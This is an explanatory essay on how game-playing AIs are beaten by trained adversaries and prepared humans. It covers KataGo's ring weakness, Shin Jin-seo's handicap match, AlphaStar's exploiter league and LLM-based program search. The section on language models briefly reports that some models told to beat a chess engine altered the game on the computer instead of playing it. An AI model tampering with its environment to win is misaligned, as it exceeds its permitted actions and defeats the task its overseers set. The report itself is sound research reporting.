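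The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer victim at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may have little incentive to explore positions with large rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

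In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues reported better results from a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. They took 24 games the original adversary had played against KataGo and had their networks play on from positions that already contained a ring. The mixed network lost to the adversary 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network.

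That is a large improvement, but the adversary was trained to beat a different program. KataGo's training on ring positions had also worked well against that adversary and then failed against a newly trained one. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their mixed network, so its resistance to such an attack is unknown.

Their experiment also complicates the case against self-play, because the convolutional network still handled rings badly even though both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples may be the more basic problem.

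### Another best response, or a general discovery?

One can read these results as separate wins over separate frozen opponents. No practical Go program plays at equilibrium, so training against a newly frozen one for long enough should produce another winning strategy. On this reading, we learn little about Go programs as a group from the adversaries' wins.

The adversaries' narrowness supports this reading. They mostly stopped winning once the victim had practised against their attack. The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to KataGo's training, which had left fewer openings. The gift adversary did well only against recent KataGo networks.

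But the theory predicts only that a winning strategy exists. It gives no reason to expect that the same kind of strategy would beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, a vision transformer and several generations of KataGo, or that training would find it using a small fraction of the victim's compute. The wins over Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are especially hard to explain as best responses to those programs, because the adversary had never trained against either.

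Most of the later adversaries started from ones that already captured rings, so further training was unlikely to lead them to a different strategy. The fresh adversary is better evidence that the weakness to ring captures is common, because it started without that strategy and still learned it. The gift adversary started from the same early version as the fresh adversary but found a different weakness, so ring captures are not the only way to exploit the victim.

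The gift attack also shows that a narrow adversary can reveal a broader weakness. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions too. The adversary was not good at beating those networks because it had learned to reach the positions against one particular network. Much the same seems true of large rings, which these programs share a tendency to misjudge, although each trained adversary is close to being a specialist in one opponent.

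At 4,096 visits, new ring adversaries won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network, 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network. The adversaries' training differed, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat. But if each attack were an isolated flaw, adding its positions to the training data should leave the next attacker looking for something unrelated, and these figures give no sign that ring attacks were running out.

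### Where Go programs stand in 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since those tests. In May 2024, its developers released the first of a larger series of networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed more work to run it. KataGo's training site lists more strong networks from March and April 2026, and the project has now generated more than 95 million training games.

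KataGo has also adopted transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights at essentially the same speed, but gives no results for rings. The earlier vision transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem, though KataGo's network is stronger and may well behave differently.

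In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, number of liberties and kind of eyes, and they can be involved in fights with several other groups. Developers can add many examples, but some combinations will always be missing, whereas people can usually grasp the idea from a few examples.

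KataGo's ordinary strength is a separate matter from this weakness. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, playing for territory in the deciding game. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that a month later the champion Ke Jie said people could beat the best programs through a "bug" rather than by real strength. His remark suggests that the weakness survives in some strong programs, but it is not a test of KataGo's latest networks.

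KataGo probably resists the known attacks well, but a newly trained adversary could probably still beat it. The evidence for this comes mainly from networks from 2024 and earlier. Testing it would require freezing one of the 2026 networks and training an adversary against it with substantial compute.

Defending against a known attack takes comparatively little compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program can practise against many more of them. They also suggest training methods that use a whole population of strategies, or letting the victim keep learning while an attacker trains against it, so that the attacker no longer has a frozen opponent.

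## Human players who beat Go programs by preparation or by a known flaw

Go players use handicaps to measure differences in strength. The weaker side takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, so someone who gives a rival four stones and still wins half the games is about four stones stronger. In early 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, gave a program built on KataGo nine stones and beat it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo. Together, these results would make Pelrine about eleven stones stronger than Shin. The programs were different versions and the games were few, but that conclusion wouldn't be credible even with a thousand games, because Pelrine used the ring-capturing strategy while Shin won mostly by playing good Go.

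### Pelrine's games

Pelrine was the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6 dan amateur when he was active in tournaments, comparable to an international master in chess. He learned from the adversary's game records how to surround a group that was itself surrounding some of his stones. He played without computer help.

His longest series was against JBXKata005, then the strongest program that people could play on the Go server KGS. *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games under the server's normal conditions. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. With only 15 games, his true win rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which would still be extraordinary for an amateur. Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, stressed that the winner wasn't even a professional.

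Pelrine also beat a newer KataGo network and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions a move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 positions a move. The trained adversary he learned from had won only about 6% of its games against Leela Zero, and neither he nor the adversary had prepared for that program. A person who understands the plan can adjust it when the opponent replies unexpectedly.

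Pelrine's nine-stone game was also against JBXKata005. A top human player given nine stones would win virtually every game against any human or machine. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving nine stones, and *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) describes a video in which the Go teacher Nick Sibicky uses the strategy to defeat one of the strongest programs.

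The strategy still takes some skill, and the explainer that gave a recipe for it warned readers that they probably couldn't carry it out. A player has to keep a small group barely alive inside enemy territory and stop the stones around it from breaking out, while judging which of the program's threats need an answer. Pelrine could do this because he was already good at Go, whereas the adversary he learned from loses to novices.

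### Ke Jie's "bug"

Ke Jie lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. According to 凤凰网, he said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be an idiot, playing messy moves that the program follows until it slowly loses. He called this a less elegant way to win because it relied on finding a bug rather than on real strength. He said it worked even when the human gave the program nine handicap stones.

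He also said he was shaken to see such play defeat the kind of program that had beaten him so easily. He added that he would certainly have won if he had known about the bug in 2017. Nobody can check that, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match.

The article is weak evidence about today's programs because it includes no game record or program version, and a media account uploaded it to 凤凰网, which disclaims responsibility for such posts. But the method it describes closely resembles the ring strategy. Ke Jie said that researchers had first used a very weak program to defeat an advanced one and that people then found they could do the same, which is roughly what happened with the adversary and Pelrine. His verdict also matches that of Wang and colleagues, who write that their adversaries "do not win by playing Go well".

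"Pretending to be an idiot" is misleading if it suggests that any bad move will work. The simple hand-written strategies that Wang and colleagues tried against the patched KataGo all failed. The stones in a ring attack look wasted because the program misjudges their purpose.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

A month before Ke Jie's remarks were in the news, Shin said nearly the opposite. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he said players in AlphaGo's day could lure a program into mistakes with clever moves, "but now you have to meet it with skill".

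The organisers staged Shin's match to mark ten years since Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. Shin had five hours for each game, followed by a 30-second limit per move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four graphics cards and could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in that time. Shin chose the two-stone handicap. KataGo's estimate of the starting position gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning, but that estimate is for a player who goes on to play like KataGo.

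Shin's practice results give a better idea of the difficulty. 경향신문's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* reports that before the invitation, he had never lost to the program with three stones and never won with two. He said before the match that he had since begun to win with two. But a week after the match, he told 서울신문 that while preparing he had never won with two stones, even against a weaker KataGo with less time to think. Many people in Korean Go thought one win would be a success.

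| Game | Date | Winner | Moves | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July 2026 | KataGo | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July 2026 | Shin | 290 | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July 2026 | Shin | 221 | 11.5 points |

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. He put his chances of winning below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60% to 70% if he could reach the endgame. In the first game, KataGo upset this plan with its second move, which approached a stone in the corner from an unusual distance. Shin told Son that the move may have lost KataGo about a point, but that it made a month of preparation useless. He fell behind in a middle-game fight and was losing by an estimated 28.8 points when he resigned.

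In the second game, KataGo played one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences that programs have introduced. One mistake in such a sequence can ruin a position. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, as Korea JoongAng Daily reports, and by the end a quarter of the board was settled. Later, after checking that he had enough time to calculate, he abandoned his plan and cut a large white group in two. He said afterwards that he would have played more safely if he had known how far ahead he was.

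The third game went almost entirely Shin's way. KataGo opened differently, and he spent 2 minutes and 25 seconds on his reply. He had a familiar answer that had done well in practice, but he chose another because he wanted to try something new. He then built a large area across the top and centre. In a fight in the upper right, he accepted a small loss to keep the position simple. The commentator Park Jung-sang, quoted in 세계일보, called this a tailored strategy.

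Shin also planned to exploit KataGo's habit of always playing the move it rates best. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that the program's weakness is being too perfect, since it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. A human player giving a handicap would look for complications, because solid moves alone won't recover 18 points from a careful opponent. Shin could expect KataGo to play steadily and take few wild gambles. He thought this plan worked in the third game but was reluctant to say the same of the second.

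Shin's win was partly exploitative, although most of what he did would also work against people. Following a long sequence correctly, counting territory and declining unnecessary fights are ordinary professional skills. When KataGo departed from what he had practised, he lost once and then won twice. The ring-capturing adversary has no such skills to fall back on, and it usually loses by a wide margin when its trap fails.

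Shin told 부산일보 that he did not think he had beaten AI, but had become convinced that people could narrow the gap. He rated his two wins below Lee Sedol's single win over AlphaGo in an even game, and he was not confident that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. He told 서울신문 that humans could not win an even game, even if all of humanity made it their goal.

Three games are too few to show how often Shin would win. A player who won 30% of such games would still take a three-game series about 22% of the time. 김 (2026), in *신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기*, mentions critics who called the result a "planned victory" because the terms favoured the human. That label seems unfair to Shin, given his practice record at two stones, but the critics are right that winning with a handicap does not make him the stronger player.

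### Preparing for a rival

Shin prepares for human opponents in much the same way. He uses Go programs to study their games and to find his own weaknesses. Because everyone else does this too, he tries to make his play hard to analyse. He says the contest in world finals is largely about keeping the opponent from reading one's moves.

A well-known example from chess is the 2000 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik challenged Garry Kasparov. Kramnik repeatedly answered Kasparov's king's pawn opening with the Berlin Defence, which often exchanges queens early and leads to a slow endgame. Kasparov was most dangerous in attacking positions with the queens on the board. He won none of the games, including those against the Berlin, and lost the match 8½–6½.

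Kramnik prepared the Berlin for one opponent, but it proved sound against everyone, and many leading players took it up. A strategy aimed at one opponent can therefore be good in general. Trying it on other people shows whether it is, and Wang and colleagues learned in the same way that their adversary was not a strong Go player.

### Trick plays

In Go, a trick play, traditionally called a hamete, is a move that brings an unusually good result if the opponent gives the natural reply and a bad one if the opponent knows the refutation. Most arise in the corners, where players can memorise the sequences.

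Suppose a trick play gains 15 points when it works and loses 5 when it doesn't, compared with an ordinary move. If the opponent falls for it with probability q, the average gain is

15q − 5(1 − q) = 20q − 5

The trick breaks even when the opponent falls for it 25% of the time. On average, it gains 11 points against a beginner who falls for it 80% of the time and loses 4.6 against a professional who falls for it 2% of the time. A player who reads the opponent correctly can gain from it, just as a poker professional profits from an opponent who calls too often, but this doesn't make the move itself any better.

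Whether a trick play is worthwhile also depends on the score, because a player who is far behind may need the 15 points and have nothing to lose by risking 5. This is why trick plays are common in handicap games, where White starts behind. Shin benefited from facing an opponent that doesn't choose moves this way.

As with a trick play, a simple reply defeats the ring strategy: the opponent only has to save the ring in time. But the strategy works for longer. A person who loses to a trick play can look up the answer that evening, whereas KataGo kept losing rings after its developers had added many such positions to its training.

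Go programs have also had more traditional weaknesses. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the research team mentioned two: a complicated corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, and ladders, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board. Developers have since improved the top programs enough that neither weakness gives consistent wins against them. To the team's knowledge, the ring strategy was the first to beat top programs consistently without replaying a fixed sequence of moves when the programs were searching heavily.

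### Chess against computers

Chess players developed a style of play against machines. Programs of the 1990s and early 2000s calculated short-term tactics far better than people but handled long-term plans badly, especially in closed positions, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room. A human could aim for such a position and manoeuvre slowly towards a goal too many moves ahead for the program's search to reach.

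Kasparov did this in the third game of his match against the chess program X3D Fritz, in New York on 16 November 2003. Playing White, he advanced his pawns on the queen's side and locked that part of the board by move 12. Black usually responds to such a position by advancing the f-pawn and attacking on the other side, but Fritz never moved that pawn. It brought a bishop out and immediately put it back, then later moved its king back and forth between two squares, while Kasparov won a pawn and broke through where he had more space. Fritz's operators resigned after 45 moves. Kasparov had lost the second game, and the match ended 2–2.

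Anti-computer play could also backfire. In the third game of his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, Kasparov opened by moving his queen's pawn a single square. He meant to take the machine out of its prepared openings, but the move also took him out of his own. He drew that game and lost the match. A player who gives up familiar positions to trouble one opponent also gives up some strength. Shin said something similar about his match with KataGo in 서울신문's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026), where he described abandoning his own style completely, and playing defensively only to win, as very hard.

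Kasparov's win over Fritz shares features with both Pelrine's wins and Shin's. He exploited a known flaw in a type of program, but with a sound plan that would also have troubled a human grandmaster. His moves made sense to any strong player watching, unlike Pelrine's dead-looking stones.

### Whose achievement is a prepared win?

Commenters argued over the claim in the explainer's title that strong humans beat the strongest programs. A critic found it misleading because the humans were using a strategy that a KataGo-style training run had found through considerable computation.

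The explainer's author compared this with preparing to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Anyone in that position would study Carlsen's games with a computer and play any refutation it found of one of his favourite openings. It would be odd to say afterwards that the computer had beaten Carlsen, or that a friend or an opening book had, if the move had come from there. "You win games of chess, or go, by knowing things your opponent doesn't", the author wrote, and where the knowledge came from does not affect the result.

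The critic answered with a more extreme case, in which someone trains a program to beat a perfect simulation of Carlsen, querying the simulation millions of times. The critic called it "pretty borderline" whether that person would then have beaten Carlsen, and said that at some level of computer assistance the person would clearly no longer be the one playing.

The author replied that a computer feeding moves to a player during the game would be cheating, but that preparation is limited because no one can memorise every line that might arise. The computer has to supply something compressed that the player can remember and apply in new positions. When a human coach supplies this, we call it an insight or a strategy, and the player who masters it gets credit for the wins. The author would object only if the lesson were absurdly simple, such as two opening moves that caused Carlsen to have a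 stroke.

The author seems right about Pelrine. He had no memorized list of moves to follow, and he also used the idea against Leela Zero, which the adversary could rarely beat. But the critic is right that the match score doesn't reflect the discovery of the strategy, which came from Wang and colleagues' training run. Pelrine deserves credit for understanding the strategy and playing it well, which is a smaller achievement than finding a flaw in KataGo on his own during a game.

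The objection about copies also applies to Shin, though more weakly. He practised against KataGo at home and believed the program he would face was about as strong, even though he had never played on the match hardware. No human champion gives a challenger that kind of access. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a refutation would work on Carlsen anyway, since he probably has an answer ready that he has had no reason to show in public. A challenger would have to guess at that answer, but can test ideas on KataGo itself as often as time allows because its developers publish its networks.

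### Does beating a weakness show excellence?

Philosophers of sport have argued about similar questions for decades. On a strict reading of what they call formalism, the rules define a game completely, so a legal win needs no further justification. Robert Simon named a rival view "broad internalism" in *Internalism and Internal Values in Sport* (2000). It holds that a game also has unwritten principles, which we find by asking what skills the game is meant to test.

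J. S. Russell defended a principle of this kind in *Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?* (1999). He discusses an 1887 baseball game in which a Louisville player who had just scored got in the catcher's way so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade base runners to interfere, but a player who has scored is no longer a base runner. The umpire disallowed the second run anyway. Russell thinks the umpire was right, because officials should interpret the rules to protect the skills a game is meant to bring out.

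The passing trick that Wang and colleagues' first adversary used looks a lot like the Louisville player's move. It is legal under the rules as written, and it wins by avoiding the contest over which stones are alive. The ring strategy is harder to dismiss, because judging whether a group will live or die is a central skill of Go, and Pelrine judged it correctly where KataGo did not. His games were also decided entirely on the board, so his play doesn't fit the usual meaning of gamesmanship, a word Stephen Potter popularized in 1947 for ways of winning without actually cheating, such as putting an opponent off with a remark.

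A broad internalist could still be unsure how much excellence the wins show. A player with a few months' experience might have saved the ring that KataGo lost, so judging that position better than KataGo did is not very impressive. It was harder to reach such positions repeatedly against a program that outplays everyone elsewhere on the board.

Nicholas Dixon's *On Winning and Athletic Superiority* (1999) argues that a central purpose of competitive sport is to find out who is better, and calls a contest failed when the better side loses through such things as cheating, refereeing errors or bad luck. Pelrine was playing to find out whether a person could use the adversary's strategy unaided, and his 14 wins served that purpose very well. They would count as failed contests if their purpose had been to find the better all-round Go player. Shin's match didn't test who was better in an even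 game either, because it was played with a handicap, and he had already conceded that the program was stronger.

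## Exploiter agents used to strengthen a StarCraft program

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind completed in 2019, became stronger partly by training against opponents that were good at little besides beating it. DeepMind deliberately trained these opponents, which it called exploiters. Their objective was about as narrow as that of the Go adversary that beat KataGo, but DeepMind did not plan to enter them in tournaments.

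In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout to learn the opponent's plans. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server.

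### How the league worked

A program that trains only against its current self can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement of these results, *AlphaStar*, gives the example of an agent that mostly plays rock. Its successor learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Training against all earlier versions is one remedy, but DeepMind found that it wasn't enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. The announcement compares the eventual solution to practising with friends who expose a player's flaws but don't need to beat everyone else.

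DeepMind's league trained 12 agents at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 started from networks trained to imitate human games. Over 44 days, the league saved almost 900 frozen copies of these agents and kept them as opponents.

The main agents had to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to past main exploiters and to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. When agent A needed a frozen opponent, the system chose player B with a probability proportional to

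(1 − chance that A beats B)^p

where p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose A beats three frozen players in 100%, 50% and 10% of games. With p = 1, A never plays the first, plays the second 36% of the time and plays the third 64% of the time. With p = 2, the third player's share rises to 76%.

This rule makes an agent train against a rare but effective counter-strategy even when losing to it has little effect on the agent's average win rate. An agent that always beats 99 players and always loses to one has an average win rate of 99%, so fixing that weakness would barely raise its average. The rule would match it only against the one player it can't beat.

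A main exploiter trained only to beat the main agents. If it won fewer than 20% of its games, it could first practise against their earlier versions. Once it beat all three current main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system froze a copy. It then reset the exploiter to the imitation network to encourage it to find a different weakness.

League exploiters trained against all the frozen players to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They too added a copy of themselves to the league when their win rate passed 70% or they ran out of time, but they reset only a quarter of the time. Neither kind of exploiter faced opponents trained to beat it.

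### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of exploiter in a smaller experiment that used one map, Protoss on both sides and less training.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters also added | 1,824 | 62% |

For scale, the game's built-in "elite" opponent was rated 603. Relative population performance compares two leagues when each uses its best mix of players against the other. A high score means that a league can exploit the other's players without being too exploitable itself. The score doesn't measure the main agent's win rate against its worst opponent.

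A separate comparison, without exploiters, did measure worst results. Pure self-play produced a rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged only 46% over training. Mixing self-play with games against difficult past versions raised the rating only slightly, to 1,540, but raised that average to 71%.

The ratings may overstate the strength of the league with both kinds of exploiter, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run. The full run provides cleaner evidence, because Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 agents kept out of the league, each trained to follow a particular human strategy. The main agents did better against them as training went on. Human data contributed more to AlphaStar's strength than exploiters did. In the smaller experiment, removing all human data cut the rating from 1,540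 to 149.

The exploiters were specialists, as intended. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and around 200 among main agents alone. The larger number of exploiters can't account for this difference. If a quarter of the players were main agents, about 1 in 64 groups of three would contain only main agents. If cycles were equally common in all groups, there would then have been nearly 48,000 among main agents alone.

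Vinyals and colleagues don't describe any one exploiter's winning strategy, but DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes similar strategies in a preliminary league, where some agents were trained to beat one specific competitor. Early on, the league's agents favoured quick rushes with Photon Cannons, fixed towers that a player can build beside the enemy's base, or with Dark Templars, which are hard to detect. DeepMind called these strategies "cheesy" and risky. The agents abandoned them as training progressed, although cannon rushes later caused trouble for the finished program.

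### Building a strong strategy from narrow ones

The league resembles an older method called double oracle, which *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) credits to McMahan and colleagues in 2003. Double oracle starts with a version of a game restricted to a few strategies. It finds an equilibrium of that version, computes a best response to the equilibrium from the full game, adds that response to the allowed strategies and repeats.

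Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the pool. With rock and paper allowed, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response is scissors, which joins too. With all three allowed, the equilibrium is uniform play, no response earns more than 0, and the method stops. Each of the three strategies is as exploitable as possible on its own, but the final mixture can't be exploited. Self-play found the same best responses but kept cycling because it discarded the old ones.

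*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this to games too large for exact calculation, under the name policy-space response oracles. The method starts with a random player, trains each new response by reinforcement learning and estimates the table of results by simulation. The paper also warns that best responses to an equilibrium mixture can fail in situations the mixture never reaches. The best responses built from recorded poker hands had a similar problem.

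Double oracle produces a mixture of strategies, which can include its narrow best responses. AlphaStar's final product, by contrast, did not include the exploiters. Each main agent in the final league had to learn to handle all of them with a single network.

### Spinning tops and the size of the pool

Czarnecki and colleagues use their spinning-top picture of games to explain why a pool of opponents needs variety. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, gold, that beat the other three, and a new strategy had to beat everyone in the pool. Paper would meet that requirement if the pool contained only rock, even though paper is no better overall. Only gold would meet it if the pool contained rock, paper and scissors.

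Their theorem generalises this example. They group the strategies used in an equilibrium into a cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. If a pool contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the pool must come from a better cluster. In experiments with samples of players from real games, training with small pools cycled through strategies, while training with large enough pools nearly always reached the best one. In Go, alternating attack and defence added many opponents but little variety, which may be why a new attacker still succeeded.

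StarCraft has too many strategies for a league to cover them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that even ten-minute games contain cycles of at least 2^36,000 strategies. If most of these cycles are among weak players, starting from human play should let a program skip them. This fits the finding that AlphaStar's rating dropped a lot when it was trained without human data.

The Go adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to novices, shows how much the spinning-top shape depends on which players researchers sample. For board games, Czarnecki and colleagues used standard search programs with different search settings and random seeds, and their Go board was 3 by 3. None of those programs had trained to beat one particular opponent. *JiangJun* (2023) finds the same shape in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform, but probably few of those players built a strategy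 around one rival's blind spot.

These studies support the claim that cycles become rarer among strong players who are trying to play well in general. They provide much less evidence about what a dedicated attacker can find. AlphaStar's league has few cycles among its main agents but a great many once exploiters are included. The main agents have few cycles partly because each new version was trained against the old ones.

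### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

As AlphaStar trained, its main exploiters did worse. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The decline could also mean that the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses, since they kept restarting from the imitation network while the main agents improved.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues favour the second explanation, exploitation of the objective. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league and trained it for ten days. Its main agent won 70% of its games on average against all the players in their two leagues, but only 1% against its toughest opponent. Their improved method raised those figures to 84% and 44%. The rebuilt league had less computing power and training time than DeepMind's, so the original may not have been as fragile.

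Huang and colleagues, however, point to published games in which human Grandmasters easily beat the original AlphaStar with cannon rushes. DeepMind's held-out test strategies had included a cannon rush, but AlphaStar's better overall results against those agents didn't mean it could handle every version of the rush a person might try. Vinyals and colleagues had also acknowledged that their anonymous online games did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly.

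Lack of variety can set in much earlier. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) copied AlphaStar's league at a much smaller scale in *TStarBot-X*. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. They got more variety by starting exploiters from networks each trained on a different part of the human data.

Huang and colleagues instead gave some exploiters a human opening to follow. Some of these exploiters practised openings that already worked well for the main agent, and others tried openings that it rarely carried out correctly. The team also trained its agents to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded them for useful scouting.

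Three professionals then played 20 games each against the finished program and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. The program's results declined as the professionals learned how it played, and it finished with records of 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. None of them found a strategy that beat it consistently, but the decline suggests that it might have done worse in a longer series.

### Fresh exploiters in Street Fighter

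Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, tested how well several training methods protect a program against a new exploiter. They used the fighting game Street Fighter, with both sides playing Ryu. After training, they froze the best-rated policy from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives separate figures for policies that play on the left and right of the screen.

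| Training method | Policy's Elo rating (left / right) | Fresh exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning independently | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with different learning speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
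| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

Most of the multi-agent methods reduced exploitability, but only slightly. Results varied by up to five percentage points across three training runs, so some of the differences may be noise. On the left side, the league policy was rated 600 points above the policy from independent learning, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. But new exploiters beat both policies almost equally often.

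Li and colleagues report that people could also beat the trained policies rather consistently with simple strategies, such as a defensive posture combined with well-timed low kicks.

The results don't rule out league training as a defence at higher levels of play. The game's built-in opponent was rated higher than every policy on the right side and all but the league policy on the left, so these programs may have been in the wide part of the spinning top, where a pool needs the most variety. They also lacked the human game data that helped AlphaStar so much.

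A final win rate also doesn't show how hard an attack was to learn. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured robustness by the amount of training an attacker needed. In two simple environments, programs that had trained against larger pools of opponents tended to be more robust. A defence could therefore considerably increase the training an attack requires, even if an attacker that trained long enough eventually won nearly every game.

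### When a narrow win is what the designers want

An exploiter that beat all three main agents in 75% of games and lost to everyone else would be a failure if DeepMind released it as a StarCraft player. In the league, however, it would pass the 70% threshold, and the main agents could train against its frozen copy to work on the weakness it exploits.

Exploiter agents can also find flaws in their own objectives. Huang and colleagues first rewarded their exploiters for making buildings and units that closely matched a target list. On unfamiliar openings, the agents tended to make the common items and skip the critical ones. An agent that made 18 of 20 items could collect most of the reward while leaving out the building that the strategy depended on. The main agent would then get no practice against the opening that the researchers wanted to test.

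Huang and colleagues changed the reward so that it counted correct items only up to the first mistake. An agent that got the fifth item wrong received credit for four, no matter how many later items it got right. They also trained the agent directly towards the item it had missed.

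## Language models told to beat a fixed opponent

AlphaStar's exploiters used reinforcement learning to find ways of beating particular opponents. Language models can do similar work by writing and revising the source code of game-playing programs, and they can also play games themselves. When researchers told several models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game, some altered the game instead of playing it.

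### Rewriting programs for capture the flag

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a maritime capture-the-flag contest with three players on each side. A team scores by carrying the enemy's flag back to a corner of its own territory. The contest ranks entries by total captures, so a heavy win over a weak entry counts for a lot, as it does under computer poker's total bankroll rule. The researchers turned to language models after the policies they had trained by reinforcement learning failed to outperform handwritten programs.

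The search starts from four handwritten programs and runs for 400 iterations. It chooses a program to improve, favouring high scorers but also giving turns to programs it has rarely tried. A language model receives that program's code, the rules and the results against each opponent, and returns a complete new program. If the new program runs, it plays three games against every opponent in the pool and receives a fitness score:

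F(c) = w1 × m(c, o1) + w2 × m(c, o2) + … + wn × m(c, on)

Here c is the program, o1 to on are the opponents, and the weights w1 to wn add up to 1. The measure m is either the win rate against an opponent or the average score against it, capped and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

If m is the win rate, F is the chance of beating an opponent drawn from the pool with the given weights. A fixed pool is therefore equivalent to a single fixed opponent who picks one of n strategies before each game, and the program with the highest possible F is a best response to that opponent.

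The team's system, FAMOU, adds each new champion the search finds to the pool with a high weight, so later programs have to beat it as well as the original opponents. Double oracle builds up its list of strategies in much the same way. FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion does worst against. Suppose five opponents have a weight of 0.2 each, and the champion always beats four of them and never beats the fifth, giving it a fitness of 0.8. After the change, the fifth opponent has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each, so the champion's fitness drops to 0.6 and any improvement against the fifth opponent counts twice as much. FAMOU also retests promising programs over 20 games per opponent.

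Li, Ge and colleagues compared FAMOU with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, both of which they ran with a fixed pool. They ran each system three times with each of two language models, then tested the resulting programs against five opponents from training and five new ones. The table gives average win rates.

| System | Language model | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
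| FAMOU | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

ShinkaEvolve's best programs did slightly better than FAMOU's DeepSeek programs against opponents from the training pool, but won barely a third of their games against new opponents. Someone who tested only on the training pool would have preferred ShinkaEvolve's programs.

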